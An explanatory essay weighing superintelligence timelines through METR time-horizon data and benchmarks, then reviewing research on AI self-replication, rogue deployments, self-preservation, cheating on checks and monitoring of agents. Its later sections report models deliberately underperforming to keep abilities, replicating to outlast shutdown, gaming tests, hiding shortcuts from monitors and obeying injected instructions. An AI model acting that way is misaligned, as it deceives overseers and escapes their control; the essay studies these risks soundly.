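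In a 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. About a third of all the researchers surveyed were therefore optimistic on balance but still saw a considerable chance of disaster. The combined forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was then 2047.

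By the 2024 round, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of control had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18 per cent. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites this survey as evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products, since most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

Although the researchers gave high estimates of risk, extinction was not their main worry, and they disagreed on policy. False information seriously concerned 83 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their primary concern. While 72 per cent of the 2024 respondents wanted more safety research, 34 per cent preferred faster development over the following five years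 and 34 per cent preferred slower. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

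## What measurements of AI progress say about the timescale

METR, whose study of Anthropic led several forecasters to change their dates in November 2026, also publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. If the trend continues, AI will be completing month-long software projects well before 2030. How much that shows about superintelligence depends on what METR measures.

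### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 70 per cent on a test is a poor guide to what an AI could do at work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measuring AI ability by the time humans need to do the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a shorter account by the research group Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*, explain the procedure.

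1. Researchers collect self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. They pay skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, they use estimates.
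3. An AI agent attempts each task about six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.
4. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which gives the agent's chance of success at any task length.
5. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80.

One simple curve of this kind is p = 1/(1 + t/h), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50 per cent horizon. If h is four hours, the agent succeeds at half of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take under two and a half minutes. Real curves can be steeper or flatter, but the horizon always depends heavily on the success rate required.

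A horizon of two hours describes how difficult a task is, measured by the time people need for it, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being half for each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people whom METR timed were new to each task, so two hours is what a new employee or a freelancer would need. Someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

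### The trend and its revisions

In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the time horizons of several models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes at the end of 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025.

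METR revised its estimates in January 2026. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had not retested the models from before 2023, so it used their old scores to calculate the long-run trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
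| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The recent trend became steeper mainly because the new tasks changed the scores of existing models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The models had not changed, so the doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

In February METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file now gives Opus 4.6 about 12.0 hours, and the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR put the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 at 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. In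 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a warning on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

METR has since added longer tasks and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours and gave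 a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

### From twelve hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, so the horizon has to double about 3.8 times, or log₂(167/12), to reach a month. The table starts in February 2026 and also uses the two ends of the confidence interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Month reached if doubling takes 196 days | Month reached if doubling takes 129 days |
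|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | Late 2028 | Late 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | Late 2026 | August 2026 |

November's result is a rough check on the two growth rates. Over nine months, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 32 hours at the slower rate and 52 at the faster one. A 40-hour working week falls between the two, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

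The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The trend continues. An exponential curve fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But growth that will later level off looks exponential at first, so a good fit cannot rule out a slowdown.
- The long tasks have the right lengths. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.
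- The successes are genuine. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had been scored as successes.
- A 50 per cent success rate is good enough. On the simple curve above, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so reaching a month at 80 per cent takes two more doublings, or another 8 to 13 months.
- A month-long task differs from a short one only in length.

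Errors in the human times seem to have only a modest effect on the projected date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertain timings and for people who failed the tasks. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by five to eight months. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

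Longer tasks are also not always harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they are for 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length added almost no difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and 2024, so some of their rapid growth on METR's chart took little added ability. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of length, which makes the extrapolation somewhat safer, at least as far as the tasks are concerned.

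### Test tasks and real work

Most of the serious criticism of METR's chart concerns the assumption that long test tasks resemble long pieces of real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that software scores every task, that none involves other people or agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid tasks.

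In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus adds that 50 per cent is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. He argues that a model with a 16-hour horizon may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' own tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. So the 50 per cent horizon on real research work was only about two or three hours in October, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

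The same figures show rapid improvement. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. So on real work too, the length of task that agents could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least at these low rates. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so some of the rise could come from a different mix of tasks.

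Ramez Naam uses such data against forecasts of imminent superintelligence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. By Faisal's account, he puts the real-work horizon at 80 per cent success at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Even a fortyfold gap is only 5.3 doublings, so if real work improved as fast as test scores, it would be about two or three years behind. Naam's more important claim is that real work is improving more slowly, so the gap keeps growing. He bases this on OpenAI's figures from June to October, which is a short period from which to project decades ahead.

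### The Epoch index and the proofs

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score, so it covers more than software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points is roughly four months' progress. OpenAI measured a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index. Neither figure suggests that progress is slowing.

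Mathematics changed more abruptly. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so AI was doing more than finding exceptions that people had missed.

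These results disprove a common version of the timescale rebuttal, that AI can only rearrange what people already know. But proofs are unusually easy to check. A model can try thousands of approaches while a program rejects every one that fails, whereas people have no such program for checking a policy design or a choice of research topic.

### Uneven ability

In the same month, Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When Epoch graded the work by hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings. Epoch's staff are skilled researchers, so the standard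 is demanding, but superintelligence would have to exceed it easily.

METR had similar results with tasks that need judgment. It asked models to design tests of AI for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough. Models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. However, they had improved at designing tests. A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", whereas it rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it cannot yet estimate a trend.

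Models also make mistakes on questions that people find easy. In November Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 such questions based on ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When models had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Most errors came from misreading images.

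Small error rates matter in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time. People make mistakes too, but a worker who notices and repairs them can still finish. An agent's success at long tasks therefore depends on both how few errors it makes and how well it detects them.

### Do these numbers measure distance to superintelligence?

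METR's chart and Epoch's index both give a rough measure of how fast AI is progressing, but nobody knows how much further it has to go on either scale, so neither is enough to work out how long that will take.

The time horizon is hard to apply here because METR defines the length of a task by how long people take. The Riemann hypothesis had no length in that sense, since nobody had ever proved it. An AI that could do every task people can, however long, at least half the time would have an infinite horizon, but a horizon that keeps doubling at a steady rate never becomes infinite. For AI to reach that level, which is still short of superintelligence, horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially or stop mattering once they were long enough.

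Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units. A rise in an index score from 146 to 160 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 174, whereas one extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. If he is right, it makes little sense to say that AI ability as such is growing exponentially or slowing down, although either can be true of a particular score. His argument applies equally to sceptics' claims that progress has stalled.

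Proofs are better evidence of superhuman ability, since the best mathematicians had tried these problems and failed. Superintelligence, however, means exceeding the best people in virtually every field, so when it arrives depends more on AI's weakest fields than on its strongest. Judging by Epoch's test, a model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be worse than a good employee at ordinary research. But if AI becomes very good at AI research, it may find ways to improve its own judgment and perception, so its ability at AI research is a better guide to the timescale than its average ability across all fields.

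### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Progress has depended on rapidly growing computing power, and its cost cannot keep growing at the same rate for long. A company that spent $1 billion on training its best model and tripled the amount every year would be spending $729 billion after six years. Cheaper chips and better methods would reduce the bill, but if progress depends mainly on spending, it will probably slow within a decade. Electricity is another limit, since power stations and grid connections take years to build even when a company can pay for them.

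Some of the recent speed may also come from a change that companies cannot repeat. Before 2024 they spent little on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, so they could multiply that spending many times while it was a small part of the total. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget, and horizons might go back to doubling every seven months. In the table above, that would move a month-long horizon from mid-2027 to early 2028, a delay of less than a year.

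Data is a more serious constraint for work that needs judgment. Companies can add to the limited supply of good human writing by generating problems for models to practise on, but they need a reliable way to mark the answers. Programs can mark code and proofs, but skilled people need hours to mark a research plan, and they often disagree.

Some results also take a long time to arrive. A model that gets the result of a trial in one minute can run more than 500,000 trials in a year, each building on the last. If the result takes three months, as it might for a crop or a new drug, it can run only four. Running many trials at once gives the model more examples, but it still has to wait three months for the results before it can use them to design the next batch.

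The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment by METR that measured how well AI agents do costly research. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement costs about $2,500 of human effort, most of it spent on ideas that fail. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, tried to improve on an already fast version. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. People were better value than any of the models at budgets above a threshold of at most $3,300. This supports the view that agents do well on cheap, quick problems and then run out of good ideas, although the newer models were clearly better than the older ones.

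AI's contribution to AI research, by contrast, points to a shorter timescale. METR studied Anthropic and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### What "decades away" would now have to assume

In 2015, someone could argue that superintelligence was decades away by listing what machines could not do. Machines can now do many of those things and are getting better at the rest, so anyone making the argument today has to predict what will stop the improvement.

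One such forecast is that growth in task length will slow sharply. The table shows how long it would take to reach a year of human work, about 2,000 hours, from two starting points in late 2026: a working week at 50 per cent success on METR's tasks, and Naam's much lower estimate for real work at OpenAI.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every two years |
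|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, 50% success, METR's tasks | 5.6 | 2 years | 3 years | 11 years |
| 16 minutes, 80% success, real work | 12.9 | 4.5 years | 7 years | 26 years |

Even from Naam's starting point, AI that progressed at either of METR's rates would be able to complete year-long projects within seven years. A sceptic who puts such projects more than two decades away has to expect the doubling time to lengthen to around two years, almost four times the long-run average on METR's tasks, and stay there. The limits on money and power could cause that, particularly after 2030, but the sceptic would also have to explain why AI that does more and more of the research will not find cheaper methods.

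The other possibility is that task length is the wrong thing to measure. Agents might complete year-long software projects and still lack something that superintelligence needs, such as the judgment to choose a worthwhile question, or competence in the physical world. Marcus's position is close to this, and the results from Epoch and METR on judgment give it some support. A sceptic who holds this view has to expect that neither larger models nor AI-assisted research will supply the missing ability for decades. The only trend in judgment so far comes from one of METR's tasks, on which performance rose from "clearly below" the bar to "borderline above" it in one year. That is too little evidence for a confident forecast in either direction.

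## Tests of self-replication and self-preservation

Two claims in the autonomy rebuttal concern how machines behave, so researchers can test them. One is that a machine cannot copy itself unless somebody builds it to. The other is that machines have no tendency to preserve themselves or their goals, or, as Zador and LeCun put it, that AI lacks a survival instinct. According to *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and later studied the brain to build intelligent machines, told a Silicon Valley audience that AI is not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate is.

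### What replication requires

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could replicate itself. A physical machine would have to collect raw materials, make each of its parts and assemble them. A program is far easier to copy, because it consists of files that any computer can duplicate exactly. The hardware already exists, and the copy has all the original's abilities as soon as it starts.

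Self-replication takes more than copying files. The program also has to obtain a computer powerful enough to run the copy, start it there and keep it running, which takes money or the use of somebody else's machine. Large language models need expensive chips, so many fewer computers can run one than can run an ordinary virus.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) set a higher standard, called "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system meets it if it can earn money, spend it on computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. The system does not have to escape from its developer, because somebody might already have leaked or stolen its files.

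### Would the damage be limited?

By 2015 Hawkins was less worried about copying. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote his argument that an intelligent machine replicating in a computer network could cause great harm but could not kill everyone, because people can always turn the network off, "even if painful". They reply that turning it off is probably impossible, though they offer little support for this, and that a system might start to replicate as a means to almost any goal.

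How far an AI spreads depends largely on whether people can remove copies faster than the copies multiply. Suppose a hundred copies are running, and each makes an average of 0.8 new ones before somebody removes it. The outbreak dies out after about 500 copies in all. If each makes 1.2, the number running grows by a fifth in every generation and passes 1,000 in the thirteenth. Switching off networks would slow the copying, but people would hesitate because hospitals and banks use the same networks.

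Hawkins was probably right about any program that existed in 2015. His argument is weaker against more capable systems, because copies of them can do more than replicate. Kinniment and colleagues point out that thousands or millions of copies, running for years, could improve themselves, train more advanced successors or pay people to commit crimes.

### From twelve tasks to working copies

Kinniment and colleagues, at the organisation now called METR, gave four simple agents 12 tasks that they considered easier than full replication. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file to setting up a small language model on a rented server. The agents, which ran on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, completed only the easiest tasks. The team judged them far from able to replicate, but could not rule out that the next generation would be able to.

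When a model refused a task, the staff replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let the model continue, because they wanted to measure its "ability" and not its "inclination". Nearly all later replication tests have also measured ability.

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first AI agents to make complete copies of themselves, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested agents built on two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, whose files anyone can download. An agent built on a commercial model such as GPT-4 cannot copy the model, which stays on the company's servers, so the company could shut down the original and the copy together.

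The researchers told each agent to replicate itself and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in 5 trials out of 10 and Alibaba's in 9, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the program that ran its own model, which stopped the agent too. Ten trials are too few to give a precise rate, since five successes are compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 81 per cent.

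*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the task "rather trivial" because it took about 30 steps of routine command-line work. The agents did not have to earn money or improve themselves, so they did not meet METR's standard. The critique still accepts that the researchers had plausibly shown an ability to replicate.

Some headlines reported that an AI had copied itself to avoid a shutdown. The University of Maryland's *Robots are not taking over yet* explains that the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and instructed the system to replicate. The experiment showed that a system could outlast a shutdown if someone set it up to, but did not test whether a system would try to do so unprompted.

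The Fudan results are stronger evidence about whether machines must be built to self-replicate in order to do so. The researchers gave their agents a general method of planning and access to a command line, and the models relied on their general skills for the rest of the task. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reports that 11 of 32 systems succeeded and that more capable models tended to do better. According to the LessWrong critique, it is doubtful that developers could remove the ability without crippling a model's other work with files and code. A company may therefore produce a self-replicating machine unintentionally by building a model that programs well.

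### Harder tests

Copying a program on a computer that the researchers supply leaves out the hardest parts of replication. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests more of them with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that cover obtaining a model's files, obtaining computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. On 11 of the 20, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 per cent.

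The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to start copies on new machines and keep them running. Replication requires success at every stage. A model that passes each of four stages 60 per cent of the time, with independent failures, completes all four only 13 per cent of the time. Ten attempts would give it a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but somebody might notice a failed attempt.

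RepliBench's tasks are simplified versions of real-world tasks, and in 2025 AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or would try to without instructions.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, published a test in which agents had to spread across a chain of deliberately insecure computers. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that in one year the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. In this test too, the researchers had told the models to replicate.

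Outside experts were less alarmed than the researchers. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thought that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos needs too much computing power to feasibly replicate itself. He worried more about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack. The files in one of Palisade's demonstrations took up about 119 gigabytes, and moving files that large across a monitored network would attract attention. These are good reasons to doubt that the largest models could spread unnoticed in 2026. But smaller models keep improving, so a program small enough to spread could eventually be as capable as today's best model.

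### Ability, tendency and opportunity

A system will replicate against its owners' wishes only if it can, tends to try and has the opportunity. The tests above mostly measure ability. On tendency, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

That statement supports the sceptics, but laboratory tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If testers watch 1,000 runs and see no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a company's agents performing ten million tasks a day would make up to 30,000 attempts. There is no evidence that the real figure is close to that, but ruling it out would take far more runs, or monitoring of ordinary use.

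METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers all three conditions, which it calls means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them withstand a serious effort at removal. It expected such deployments to become harder to remove within months.

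The companies could withdraw from this assessment without anyone announcing it, and METR admits that its need for good relations with them influenced some of its decisions. These conditions make the report more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it. A rogue deployment also does not require copying files to the outside world, since a company's own computers already hold the model and have the chips to run it. Expert reassurances about the size of a model's files therefore do not apply to a rogue deployment on those computers.

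### Do models protect themselves or their goals?

Experimenters have found some signs of self-preservation, mostly in situations they designed to encourage it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, examined GPT-5 before its release in 2025. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes deliberately did badly in tests to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. The goals that Apollo wrote into the model's instructions strongly affected the results, so the model did not need a survival instinct to behave this way. Like Russell's coffee robot, it had a task that it could do better by protecting its abilities.

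*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on LessWrong, points to evidence that models sometimes adjust their behavior based on how it will affect later versions of the model. In some cases they describe those versions as their future selves. This could be harmless or even useful in a model with good goals. But if a model with bad goals acted to pass them on, the model would be harder for its developers to correct.

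The same post distinguishes between a model's ability to explain the consequences of an action and the effect of that knowledge on what it does. A written train of thought is good evidence that the model can explain the consequences, but weaker evidence that this knowledge influenced its decision.

These findings are evidence against the claim that machines have no tendency to preserve themselves. They fall well short of showing a strong or general drive to do so, because GPT-5's behaviour depended heavily on the goals Apollo had assigned, and models only sometimes consider their successors.

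### Forbidden means to an assigned end

There is much more evidence that models use unauthorised means to reach goals people have assigned them. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat, for example by passing a check without doing the work it was meant to verify. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates across 25 scenarios.

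| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan explains that models often learn to cheat in training, where passing a check earns a reward whether or not the model has done the task. This can happen without anyone intending it. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent suggests that developers can do a lot about it, which supports LeCun's view that such failures are preventable. But companies released the models at both ends of the table.

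Another benchmark, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives different figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench puts Opus 5.5's cheating rate at 11 per cent, the lowest of any model, and Grok's at 78 per cent. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, said simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce the problem. He also warned that training may accidentally teach models to hide their shortcuts from monitors.

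AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five broke the rules unprompted, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's similar finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways that METR believed people would not consider.

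An outsider can also give an agent a dangerous goal, even if its owner never did. Gray Swan played the attacker and hid instructions in material that agents had to read. The attacks worked 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent against one of Nvidia's models.

### From tempting tests to ordinary use

Gray Swan's rates apply to situations that offer a chance to cheat, so estimating misconduct in ordinary work also requires knowing how often such chances arise. Suppose one task in a thousand offers one, and a company's agents perform ten million tasks a day. A cheating rate of 0.8 per cent would then mean 80 cases a day, and a rate of 62.8 per cent would mean 6,280. One in a thousand may be too low, because Gray Swan expects agents to meet such chances many times a day.

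Most of these cases would be minor, such as a faked result in a spreadsheet. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that the same behaviour could cause harm where the stakes are high. The amount of harm then depends on what the agent has permission to do, and cheating rates don't measure that.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers at OpenAI found that one model reasoned so elaborately about how its graders might score it that the researchers could not always tell whether it thought it was being tested. A model that recognises a safety test might behave less safely than in ordinary work if it wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. It might behave more safely than usual if it correctly guesses that the test rewards restraint.

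## How much autonomy people have given AI systems

People who make the autonomy rebuttal predict that developers will not let machines act on their own. Readers can now check this against what companies sell, how they run their own laboratories and what their leaders say they plan to do. Almost all the evidence concerns operational autonomy, because companies do not advertise products that pursue aims their owners did not choose.

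### Programming and AI research

Before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude had written only a few per cent of the code that engineers added to the company's software. The share had passed 80 per cent by May 2026, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. By September it was over 90 per cent, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

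These percentages are weak evidence of autonomy. An engineer who asks for a change, reads the result and accepts it has approved the step, even if Claude wrote the code. A better measure is how much of a task Claude handles between human decisions. Epoch AI's scale for this runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate comes from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

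None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, the level at which a system finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution. At this level, operational autonomy starts to become goal autonomy, because a system that picks its own problems is choosing subsidiary aims, even if the company assigned the general aim of building better AI. Anthropic's staff still choose the problems, but perhaps only because Claude does it badly, so this is not clear evidence of restraint. HotHardware reports that Anthropic considers "research taste", the judgment to decide which problems are worth solving, to be Claude's main remaining weakness.

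Anthropic monitors its AI agents almost entirely with other programs. In August about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that they made more than a billion decisions that month, and that a monitoring program screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. At one second per decision, screening a billion decisions by hand would take about 278,000 hours, a month's full-time work for some 1,700 people. A second system examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

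Jarred Sumner described a still more concentrated case in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Claude converted it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, and reading them all would have required getting through more than a line a second for twelve hours a day. Claude had a great deal of operational autonomy but no goal autonomy, because the engineers had completely fixed the aim, which was for the new program to do what the old one did. That aim also made the result much easier to check than most work of that size.

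### Who approves an agent's actions

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action, but they could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. That seems right, although experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more correction.

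Much in the study supports the sceptics. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Among actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than people stopped it, especially on complex tasks. However, Claude classified the data and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is an upper limit. Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent), probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of small steps. The longest turns also grew longer. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out,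 which suggests that Claude was becoming more capable and people were also allowing it to do more.

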